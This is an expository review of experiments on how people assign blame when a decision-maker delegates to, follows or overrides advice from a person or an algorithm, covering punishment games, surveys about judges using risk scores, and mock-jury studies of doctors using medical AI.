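In the experiments so far, nobody could punish people for their choices. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) added punishment, in games with students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split, 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, 9 each for himself and player B and 1 each for two receivers. He could also delegate the choice to B, who couldn't refuse it. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven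 points away from the others.

The receivers decided in advance how they would punish in every possible situation. Bartling and Fischbacher could therefore compare punishments for the same unfair split when different players had chosen it. In another version of the game, A could delegate to a computerized die that chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. The average punishments for the unfair split were:

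| Version of the game | Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could delegate to B | A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A could delegate to B | B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could delegate to a die | A | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A could delegate to a die | The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds, and B received most of the punishment instead. Delegating to a die cut A's punishment by about a third. Receivers also judged A by what B later chose. If A delegated and B chose the fair split, A lost only 0.24 points, although he had done the same thing as when B chose the unfair one.

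In a version of the experiment where receivers couldn't punish anyone, 17 percent of A players delegated to B. When receivers could punish, 56 percent did. The wish to avoid punishment explains this increase, since nothing else about the game had changed. After punishment, A players who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times with changing partners, 53 percent of A players delegated in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five, and receivers never became harsher towards those who delegated.

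### From delegating to following advice

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that companies hire management consultants partly to shift blame, even though consultants only advise. Whether advice can do this depends on why receivers spared player A. Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold a player responsible according to how much his move raised the chance of the bad outcome:

responsibility = increase caused by the player's move ÷ total increase caused by all players' moves

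Suppose a receiver initially thinks that the unfair split has a 30 percent chance of happening, and that 40 percent of B players would choose it. When A delegates, the chance rises from 30 to 40 percent. When B chooses the unfair split, it rises to 100 percent. A caused 10 of the 70 percentage points, so A is 14 percent responsible and B 86 percent. In the experiment, about a quarter of the points that receivers deducted from the two players came from A. Bartling and Fischbacher found that this measure predicted punishment better than theories in which people punish unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

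The measure also applies to a judge with an adviser, though here the judge makes the last move. Suppose observers think there is a 50 percent chance that a judge will release a certain defendant. A colleague recommends release, which raises the chance to 80 percent, and the judge then releases him. The colleague accounts for 30 points of the 50-point rise to certainty and the judge for 20, so the judge is 40 percent responsible. If judges nearly always followed such advice, the recommendation might raise the chance to 95 percent, and the judge's share would fall to 10 percent. By this measure, a judge who follows advice is less responsible the more often other judges follow it.

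Under this measure, a judge who decides alone is 100 percent responsible. So is a judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain him, because the advice made release less likely. The measure therefore predicts a shielding effect but no override penalty. If observers do blame an overriding judge more than one who had no adviser, there must be some other explanation, such as that she ignored a warning.

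Bartling and Fischbacher also assume that only people can be responsible, so chance can't reduce anyone's share. If observers see an algorithm as a kind of die, their measure implies that following it won't protect the judge from blame. But the die did protect player A from some punishment, which suggests that observers are more lenient than the measure predicts.

### Punishing people who relied on a machine

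People use algorithms for their accuracy, which makes them quite different from dice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested delegation to an algorithm at a German university. The 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. One randomly drawn answer determined whether that participant got the money. Some people could delegate to another person in the session, and others to an algorithm that made about as many mistakes as the participants.

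The affected participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points (4 euros), and stated in advance the amounts for success and failure, with and without delegation. A decision-maker who relies on her own answers is in the position of an official who decides alone, so comparing her pay adjustments with those of a decision-maker who delegates can show whether delegation shields people from blame.

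After a failure, people who could delegate to a human received 7.3 points on average if they had used their own answers and 8.3 if they had delegated, a difference that could be chance. People who could delegate to an algorithm received 8.5 if they had used their own answers and 13.0 if they had delegated, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The averages are positive because participants tended to reward each other even for failures, so what Feier and colleagues describe as avoiding punishment was getting a reward about 44 cents larger.

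Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. But they tested each kind of delegate separately against people's own work. Their conclusion holds only if the 4.4-point gain from using the algorithm is reliably larger than the 1-point gain from using a person. Based on their published p-values, a difference that large between the two gains would arise by chance about one time in five. The experiment is decent evidence that the algorithm gave some protection, but weak evidence that it gave more than a person would.

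Participants didn't seem to be looking for protection from blame anyway. In the algorithm group, 56 percent delegated, compared with 46 percent in the human group, and this difference could also be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more mistakes delegated more often, as they would if they simply wanted the other person to get paid.

A human delegate protected people well in the Zurich experiment but hardly at all in the puzzle experiment. In Zurich, the delegate knowingly chose the unfair split, and receivers could punish him. In the puzzle experiment, the delegate had simply made a mistake, and the affected participant could adjust only the decision-maker's pay. Blame may not shift to a delegate who meant no harm and cannot be punished. However, Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Hill in which people shifted blame to a delegate who was effectively powerless, which the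 Zurich measure of responsibility would not predict.

An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, suggests the opposite about machines. Participants could delegate a decision in a trust game to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved, and only 27 percent chose the algorithm. Impartial observers, who could reward or punish them, gave larger rewards for delegating to a person, whatever the outcome. Observers may have thought it careless to choose a machine when a person was available. In the later experiment, nobody who used the algorithm could have delegated to a person instead. If this explains the difference, an official who uses a tool because her office provides it should get more protection from blame than one who uses it in place of a colleague.

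In all these games the delegate makes the decision, whereas someone who takes advice still has to make it herself. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied advice using costly punishment, where punishers give something up to punish. Punishment depended on what decision-makers did and what the advice had told them to do, but selfish people who had followed an AI's advice were punished no more or less than those who had followed a person's. However, people saw selfish decision-makers as more responsible if they had followed AI advice than if they had followed a human's.

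The customers in the phone story felt less responsible after following a machine than after following a clerk, but people judging selfish decision-makers held them more responsible when they had followed a machine. The tasks were very different, and the phone experiment was small. If both results hold up, people who follow a machine may overestimate how much of the responsibility others will assign to it.

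## Survey experiments on the public and voters

The students in Zurich punished each other over small sums of money, whereas an elected judge answers to voters, who usually hear about a case only after it has gone badly. Surden's scenario assumes that these voters would accept a risk score as an excuse. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested that assumption in survey experiments on three samples of Americans.

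### A judge, an algorithm and a drunk driver

In Ozer and colleagues' story, a judge sentences a defendant in a repeat drunk-driving case. She grants probation instead of prison, and the defendant drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. They developed the story with a law enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges.

The judge's decision and the death were the same in every version, and only the advice changed. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the other six, she heard from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", an experienced probation officer, or both, and she either followed advice to give probation or overrode advice to imprison. Each respondent read one version and rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). Because one version had no adviser, Ozer and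 colleagues could separately measure the shielding effect of following advice and the penalty for overriding it.

The researchers registered three predictions before analyzing any data: (1) following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame, (2) following a probation officer's advice would protect the judge from blame about as well as following the algorithm's, and (3) following both would protect her best.

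Ozer and colleagues analyzed two samples together as Study 1. The first came from Lucid, a company that recruits survey respondents. Of its 1,500 respondents, 923 passed the attention checks. The second had 1,842 respondents from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago.

Respondents blamed the judge more when she had received advice than when she decided alone. Blame was higher by 9 percent of the ten-point scale (about 0.8 points) when she followed the algorithm and by 6 percent (about 0.5 points) when she overrode it. The override penalty was therefore positive, as predicted, but the shielding effect was negative. Even when both the officer and the algorithm had recommended probation, which should have given her the best excuse, blame rose by 5.3 percent of the scale.

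Results did not differ significantly between the two algorithm versions or among the different advisers. Respondents blamed both the judge who followed the advice and the judge who overrode it a little more than the judge who had no adviser, which a comparison of only the first two would not have shown.

Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this took nothing off the judge's share.

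The increases in blame were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 of a standard deviation, and reading about advice didn't change how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of the increases. They also acknowledge that the stories with advice differed in wording from the one without. Blame rose by similar amounts whether the judge had followed or overridden the advice, and whoever had given it, so the mere mention of an adviser could explain the whole pattern, for instance by reminding people that she could have chosen otherwise. The comparison between following and overriding is safer, since both stories mention an adviser.

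That comparison bears on Albright's explanation that Kentucky judges became more lenient because the recommendation made visible errors less damaging to them. The respondents blamed a fatal release about as much when the algorithm had recommended it as when the algorithm had advised against it. A judge who feared only these respondents' blame would have had no reason to let the recommendation sway her.

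Kentucky judges may have expected protection that the public wouldn't give them. They may also have cared more about other audiences, such as colleagues, journalists and the legislature. And Kentucky's recommendations were state policy, which may be a better excuse than the experts' algorithm in the story.

People who identified more strongly with the Republican Party added more blame when the judge had used an algorithm, whether she had followed or overridden it. Gender, age, race and education made no clear difference. People who trusted algorithms more tended to blame the judge less for following one. This was the closest Study 1 came to finding that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame, but the result just missed statistical significance.

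### Trust in experts and the duty to judge

In March 2022 Ozer and colleagues ran Study 2 to see whether the result held up and to find out why advice hadn't protected the judge from blame. They used only the algorithm versions and the version without advice. Of 3,656 respondents, 1,423 passed the attention check. Respondents again blamed the judge more when there was advice than when there was none, whether the judge followed or overrode it, but the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

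A negative shielding effect is therefore doubtful. The evidence against a large positive effect is stronger, since all three samples leaned negative. Study 2 lost 60 percent of its respondents at the attention checks, and those who remained may not judge officials as the wider public does.

Ozer and colleagues first considered whether people expect more of a judge who has an algorithmic tool, and so blame her more when she gets a case wrong. Respondents who thought the judge should have made the right decision did blame her more. But reading that she had followed an algorithm didn't raise this expectation, so higher expectations couldn't explain any extra blame for following one.

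Trust in experts mattered more. Respondents rated their distrust of seven kinds of experts. When the judge decided alone, trust made almost no difference to blame. When she overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33 percent more than people with the least. When she followed it, the most trusting blamed her about 17 percent less, though this difference could have been due to chance.

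Only the respondents who trusted experts most, a minority, blamed the overriding judge more than the judge who had no tool. Most people seem to have thought it reasonable for a judge to reject an expert's advice. Surden's override penalty may therefore apply to only part of the public. A judge who cares mainly about the opinion of people who trust experts, such as other professionals, could have more reason to defer than one who cares about the public as a whole. However, Ozer and colleagues couldn't randomly assign trust, and people who trust experts may differ from others in ways the analysis missed.

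Their other explanation was abdication. After reading the story, respondents said how far the decision had reflected the judge's evaluation or the adviser's, and whose evaluation it should have reflected. Ozer and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step:

effect through abdication = rise in the view that the judge should have relied more on her own judgment × rise in blame that goes with that view

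When the judge had followed the algorithm, respondents were more likely to think that she should have relied more on her own judgment, and those who thought so blamed her more. This view accounted for about 66 percent of the effect of following the algorithm on blame. In their comments, many respondents stressed that judges should use their own judgment because, as one put it, "they hold the office".

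The 66 percent figure is imprecise because it is a share of a small and uncertain total. The estimated effect through abdication was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.15 of a point on the ten-point scale. If that is two-thirds of the total, following the algorithm added only about a quarter of a point of blame in Study 2, and that increase could be due to chance.

Ozer and colleagues randomly assigned who read about an algorithm, but they couldn't randomly assign who thought the judge should have relied on herself. Respondents formed that view after learning that a pedestrian had died. Someone angry with the judge might have looked for a reason and settled on her use of the algorithm, in which case the blame came before the accusation of abdication. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that mediation analysis is vulnerable to such problems and that the result was not very robust in their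 sample.

Abdication also can't explain why blame rose in Study 1 when the judge overrode the algorithm, because a judge who overrides it has used her own judgment. If people do resent abdication, Study 1 suggests that they resent it about as much when a judge follows a probation officer. The theory has some support as an explanation of why following advice protects judges so little, but much less as a claim that following advice makes a judge's position worse.

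Ozer and colleagues recommend that judges be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, not just repeat its output. This should help if abdication is what people object to, although none of the researchers' stories included a judge who gave such an explanation.

The experiments also tested only a release that ended in harm, because the public doesn't find out when a detention was needless. They therefore can't show how the public would judge someone who jailed a harmless person on an algorithm's advice.

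### When people pay to punish

Survey respondents pay nothing to rate a fictional judge, but Leib and colleagues made punishment costly in their experiment on selfish behavior, which compared AI with human advisers. They found clear evidence of both a shielding effect and an override penalty.

Their decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset program. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish, some read advice to share, and some read nothing. People had written part of the advice and GPT-4, a language model, had written the rest. A separate group of 633 Americans then received 70 points each and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every one they spent. They knew who had written the advice and what it had recommended, but they did not see the text. On average, they spent these amounts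 to punish a selfish choice:

| What the selfish decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.41 |
| Advice to be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Advice to be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Advice to share, from a person | 6.21 |
| Advice to share, from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish decision-makers lost about 16 points to punishment when they had no adviser, 13 points (about 20 percent less) when they had followed advice to be selfish, and 18 points (about 13 percent more) when they had ignored advice to share.

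People seem to dislike it when someone ignores advice, even bad advice. Decision-makers who shared after a person had advised them to be selfish received slightly more punishment than those who shared without advice (2.24 points against 1.92). But this effect was much smaller than that of ignoring good advice.

Leib and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, a social psychology account of how people decide what caused someone's behavior. When outside pressure can explain a bad act, observers see the act as less intentional and punish it less. When someone behaves badly despite pressure to behave well, the act looks more like their own choice.

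The judge in the drunk-driving story also had an adviser, but respondents did not excuse her. The most likely reason is that a judge's job is to weigh recommendations critically, so being persuaded by one is a poor excuse. The decision-makers in the points game had no such duty, because nobody had appointed them to use their judgment on behalf of others.

Another difference is that the judge turned out to be wrong about what the defendant would do, whereas the selfish decision-makers knew exactly what they were taking and who would go without. The algorithm only gave the judge information, but the advice to be selfish tempted the decision-makers, and people often forgive someone for giving in to temptation.

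The way each study asked its questions may also have affected its results. Each person in Leib and colleagues' experiment judged ten decision-makers in a row and answered questions about the advice before each judgment. That encourages people to compare the cases and to think the advice should affect their judgment. Each person in Ozer and colleagues' experiments read a single story. Voters also normally hear about one release at a time and have no similar case without an adviser to compare it with.

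The experiments with the judge are therefore the better guide to how the public treats officials, even though their respondents had no money at stake. Leib and colleagues show that people can excuse someone for following advice, but people may excuse private individuals, or junior employees with little discretion, more readily than judges.

### Blame for the system, its developer and its user

Ozer and colleagues found that blaming the algorithm did not spare the judge from blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found much the same in a different setting in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, where 1,153 Americans blamed AI systems, the companies that developed them and the organizations that used them.

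In one story, a technology firm's AI system rejects a woman called Taylor for a job. In another, a hospital's system classifies her as a non-critical patient although her symptoms suggest a heart attack. After eight hours in the waiting room, she either sees a doctor and gets medication, or has a heart attack and dies. A third study added patients with signs of kidney failure and stories in which Taylor was African American. The system either gave no reason for its decision, gave an ordinary reason, such as her lack of existing conditions, or gave a discriminatory one, such as her being a woman.

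An ordinary explanation barely changed how much respondents blamed anyone. A discriminatory one made them blame the developer much more and the hospital using the system somewhat more, but the AI system no more than before. How much they blamed the hospital depended most on the outcome. They blamed it considerably more when Taylor died than when she went home with medication, although it had done the same thing in both versions.

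Lima and colleagues also asked people to explain how much blame they had given the AI system. Those who thought a machine could deserve blame gave the system about 1.8 points more blame on a seven-point scale than other respondents did, after allowing for the other reasons people gave. Those who rejected the idea gave it about 1.4 points less. Both groups blamed the hospital that used it about as much as other respondents did, with gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 points. This suggests that people do not divide a fixed amount of blame between the machine and the hospital.

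These stories are only loosely comparable to an official taking advice, because the AI system makes the decision itself, nobody follows or overrides it, and the user is an organization instead of a person. No version had a human decide without AI, so the results can't show whether using the system protected the hospital from blame. They do weaken one common explanation of how it could, which is that the public blames the machine and therefore lets its owner off.

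That route looks more plausible when researchers make people divide the blame. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, a summary of a paper in *PLOS ONE*, participants read about real cases such as an AI system that added racist tags to photos. Some descriptions gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw an AI's mind as more human-like blamed it more, and when they had to distribute blame, they gave the company less. But the method partly produces this result, because any blame added to the AI has to be taken from someone else.

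Leib and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own data. They asked people to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. The finding that people saw followers of AI as more responsible rests on this small gap. The gap disappeared when people were asked about punishment, a question that concerned only the decision-maker.

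Human-like machines may also attract blame when they give advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed robots more than humans for giving the same moral advice, especially when the advice was to do nothing (5.3 against 3.4 on average). But given what Ozer and colleagues and Lima and colleagues found, officials who followed a robot's advice would not necessarily receive less blame themselves.

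### Agencies, commanders and candidates

People may judge a whole government agency differently from a named judge. In a vignette experiment, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made the decision or helped with it. In another experiment, 2,483 Dutch citizens held public organizations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. They held an organization more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had, so an agency that buys its software may face less criticism than one that develops its own.

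The Chinese result is the best evidence that using AI can protect a public authority from blame. But it is hard to compare with the American result, because the country, the type of mistake and the target of the blame all differed. An office that processes thousands of routine applications may also owe people less personal judgment than a sentencing judge does. If so, the abdication theory would predict this difference, although nobody has tested the two kinds of office side by side.

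Soldiers who use AI weapons also appear to get some protection from blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative American sample, using scenarios in which a mistake with a drone killed civilians. The more autonomy the drone had, the less respondents blamed its operator, but their view of the system's reliability hardly changed.

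Kennedy and Ozer also worked on the experiments with the judge, in which an algorithm did not reduce blame. The difference probably comes from who controls the decision. An operator whose drone chooses its own targets has less control over whom it kills, so respondents can reasonably blame her less. A judge with a risk score still decides whether to release the defendant. This matches the Zurich results on delegation and implies that an official could reduce her blame by giving up the decision altogether, even if following advice would not.

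A commander who receives AI advice and then orders a strike falls between these cases. Research on the military has mostly addressed other questions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their trust could affect how often they follow AI advice, but not how others judge them. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, an experiment listed on an April 2026 conference program, concerns how a sense of threat changes Americans' views about moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare.

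Experiments in which the public judges a minister, mayor or commander who followed or overrode AI advice are hard to find, as are experiments about officials who consulted a chatbot. Results for risk scores may not carry over to chatbots. A court or legislature chooses a risk score, and people can check the score's track record. An official who asks a chatbot on her own initiative can't say that the state told her to use it, and she may look careless for having asked. If she ignores the answer, others may never know that she asked.

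There is also little evidence about voting. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on how likely respondents were to vote for the judge, whichever version they had read. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested reactions to candidates' deceptive uses of AI among 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Democrats and Republicans who read that a candidate from their own party had used AI deceptively saw it as a greater violation of norms, but they rated the party no less favorably. Neither study involved a politician who took bad advice, but both suggest that people can disapprove of how an official used AI without changing their vote.

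A real election would be a harsher test. Respondents read about the judge once, in neutral language, whereas a rival candidate could bring up the case for months. The rival would also find it much easier to attack the judge for overriding a warning than for following a recommendation.

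## Mock-jury studies of doctors who followed or overrode AI

Unlike voters, who can hold a bad outcome against an official for any reason, jurors in a malpractice case must decide whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have. Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI for anyone to study the verdicts, so researchers run experiments with mock jurors.

### Computer aids before modern AI

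The earliest of these experiments used simple diagnostic aids. In *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read stories that ended badly for the patient. The doctor agreed with the aid, followed it against his own opinion, overrode it, or had no aid. Participants found him less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it, and about equally at fault whether he had overridden it or never had one.

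Pezzo and Pezzo found that following the aid reduced blame but overriding it did not increase blame. Even the doctor who deferred to the aid got some protection, although the abdication theory implies that people should have resented him most. The medical students judged the doctor less harshly than the undergraduates did, but they accurately predicted the undergraduates' judgments. Future doctors may therefore know that following an aid protects them from blame.

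Pezzo and Pezzo also ran a smaller experiment with 59 undergraduates, who thought less of a correct diagnosis if the doctor had used an aid. A doctor makes many correct diagnoses for every harmful mistake, so using an aid could reduce her total credit by more than it reduces her total blame.

To make their trial more realistic, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow sent a DVD of a malpractice trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The case concerned possible appendicitis, and some versions included the Alvarado score, which adds up a patient's symptoms and signs. A score of 7 indicated probable appendicitis, while a score of 4 was inconsistent with it. The doctor acted either in line with the symptoms or against them, and the patient suffered the same harm in every version.

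*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), a conference abstract, reported that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who had ignored a high score from a decision aid. The later journal version, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reports that using the aid had no influence on the verdict, so the earlier claim deserves little weight. Jurors cared whether the doctor's decision fitted the symptoms.

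Both versions report that jurors who found the doctor liable wanted to punish him more if he had overridden the aid than if he had followed it. But only the 249 jurors who found him liable rated his punishment, and the kinds of jurors who did so may have differed between versions of the trial. The average punishment could then differ even if the aid did not affect what any juror thought he deserved.

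### What malpractice law predicts

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked how malpractice law's standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, applies to doctors who use AI. Their eight scenarios vary whether the AI recommends standard treatment, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it. The patient is harmed in the four where the doctor follows wrong advice or overrides correct advice.

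According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that a doctor is currently liable only if she departs from the standard of care and injures the patient, whatever the AI recommended. If the AI wrongly recommends an unusual dose and she gives it, she is probably liable. If it correctly recommends an unusual dose and she gives the usual one, she is not liable, even though following the advice would have prevented the injury. They therefore thought doctors could use medical AI most safely to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Used that way, an AI that can find something better than standard treatment would not benefit patients.

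In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predict that doctors will be able to defend an unusual treatment by pointing to AI advice well before courts hold anyone liable for rejecting such advice. Froomkin and colleagues worried about that liability.

### Four versions of one cancer case

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested these predictions on potential jurors in March 2020. They used a story from Price and colleagues about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses a fully approved system, Oncology-AI, to recommend a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. In every version, the treatment harms the patient.

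Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating meant less risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues analyzed responses from 1,356 of the 2,060 American adults who finished the survey. Most of those they excluded had misunderstood the story. Including everyone gave similar results.

They compared four models of how jurors might think:

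| Model | What makes the doctor's decision look reasonable | Predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | Accepting the AI's advice | Both doctors who accepted do better than both who rejected |
| Follow standard care | Giving the standard dose | Both doctors who gave 900 mg do better than both who gave 4,500 mg |
| Follow both | Each of these separately | Accepting standard advice does best, and rejecting it does worst |
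| Discretion | Neither | All four doctors do about equally well |

Price and colleagues read the law as fitting the "follow standard care" model, which would protect a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice more than one who accepted it. Participants, however, rated the doctor who accepted it as more reasonable. Average ratings of reasonableness were 5.77 for accepting standard advice, 5.09 for accepting nonstandard advice, 4.55 for rejecting nonstandard advice, and 3.87 for rejecting standard advice, the order that the "follow both" model predicts.

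An average like this could also arise if some jurors considered only whether the doctor followed the AI and others only whether the doctor provided standard care. Tobia and colleagues checked for this and found that ratings in each version clustered around one value, not two. When participants were asked how much each consideration had mattered, 77 percent rated both at or above the middle of the scale. Individual jurors seem to have weighed both.

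### Separating the advice from the dose

The largest gap, 1.90 points, is between the doctors who accepted and rejected standard advice. This gap matters to a doctor deciding whether to follow such advice, but it overstates the AI's influence because the two doctors also gave different doses. The one who rejected the advice gave five times the usual amount of a chemotherapy drug, and jurors might have objected to that even if no AI had been involved.

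To isolate the AI's influence, we can compare two doctors who gave the same dose. Among doctors who gave 900 mg, the one with the AI's support scored 5.77 and the one who went against it scored 4.55, a gap of 1.22 points. Among doctors who gave 4,500 mg, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87, which is also a gap of 1.22. Giving the standard dose was worth 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. The 1.90-point gap is the sum of the two influences:

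1.90 = 1.22 for having the AI's support + 0.68 for giving the standard dose

The AI's support therefore counted for almost twice as much as standard practice, at least in this story.

No participant read about a doctor without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.22-point gap comes from shielding and how much from a penalty for overriding the AI. All of it could be the penalty. Tobia and colleagues write that accepting standard advice has a "shielding effect", by which they mean that it is safer for the doctor than rejecting it. They acknowledge that their results have no bearing on whether a doctor with AI is safer than one without it, so a hospital can't use the results to judge whether buying the system would protect its staff.

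### The same story three years later and in Germany

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults in 2023, and with 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion on the standard of care often decides the case. In the United States, jurors choose between experts hired by each side.

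Average ratings of the doctor's decision, with Tobia and colleagues' results for comparison, were:

| Sample | Accepted standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice | Rejected standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

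The article gives the physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. This is evidently a misprint for 6.07, which fits the statistical tests.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American result held up, and the four ratings did keep the same order, but the differences between them were smaller. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, mostly because participants were more forgiving of the doctor who rejected it. The gap between doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support fell from 1.22 to 0.42.

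Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The American public was surely more familiar with AI in 2023 than in 2020, yet the incentive measured in 2023 was about a third as large. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and the wording had also changed. In 2023 participants read that the patient had sued, that everyone agreed the treatment had harmed her, and that they should judge the doctor against "reasonably careful" practitioners. Thinking about a lawsuit may have made people more cautious about faulting the doctor. If so, the 2023 result is the better guide to real trials.

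The German samples differ in ways that the shared "follow both" label hides. The next table shows how much the AI's support was worth to a doctor who gave each dose:

| Sample | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

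The AI's support made hardly any difference to how German adults judged a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose, and the 0.07 gap could easily be chance. German adults were closer than Americans to the view that doctors should follow standard care. German physicians instead rated the doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as the one who accepted standard advice, as the "follow AI" model predicts. Tacconelli and colleagues still assign them to "follow both", but only about 60 physicians read each version, too few to distinguish the two models.

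German physicians also rated the fictional doctor about 0.67 points more leniently overall than American adults did. If court-appointed experts resemble these physicians, a German doctor might face less liability than an American one, whether she follows the AI or overrides it. But the physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and few may have had the specialist or courtroom experience of the experts courts usually appoint.

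Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equally reasonable. Their test treats two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for American adults. That margin is wider than the 0.71-point gap they treat as a clear preference for accepting standard advice. The American data do support the narrower claim that any gap for nonstandard advice is small. The gap was 0.13 points, with a plausible range from 0.10 in favor of rejecting to 0.36 in favor of accepting. For German physicians, the range extends to 0.67 in favor of accepting, so an incentive to accept the AI's unusual advice remains possible.

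### A radiologist with and without AI

An experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, included the comparison that the cancer studies lack. In it, 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 judged one who had missed cancer in a patient's chest. Each participant read one of five versions of the story. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes.

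In the brain-bleed story, the share of participants who sided with the patient was:

| Version | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The shielding effect is therefore 6.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and the override penalty is 16.6 points. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls the override penalty an "AI penalty", and Bernstein says its size surprised his team. They concluded that jurors would also judge a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that had correctly found cancer.

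This is the best evidence that jurors penalize a doctor for overriding correct advice, but it doesn't show that following wrong advice gives no protection. If the five versions had equal numbers of readers, about 130 people read each one. With samples of that size, the protection from following wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere between about −6 and 18 points, and the penalty for overriding correct advice between about 5 and 28. Only the penalty is clearly above zero. Its estimate is 10 points larger than the estimate for protection, but that difference could easily be chance.

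The results also run against the order that Price and colleagues expected, in which doctors would be protected for following AI advice before they were penalized for rejecting it. Mock jurors already penalize doctors for rejecting the advice, while the protection for following it is uncertain. However, Price and colleagues were writing about treatments that depart from standard care. A radiologist who overrides the AI and misses a bleed visible on the scan has made a mistake, so she can't defend herself by pointing to standard practice.

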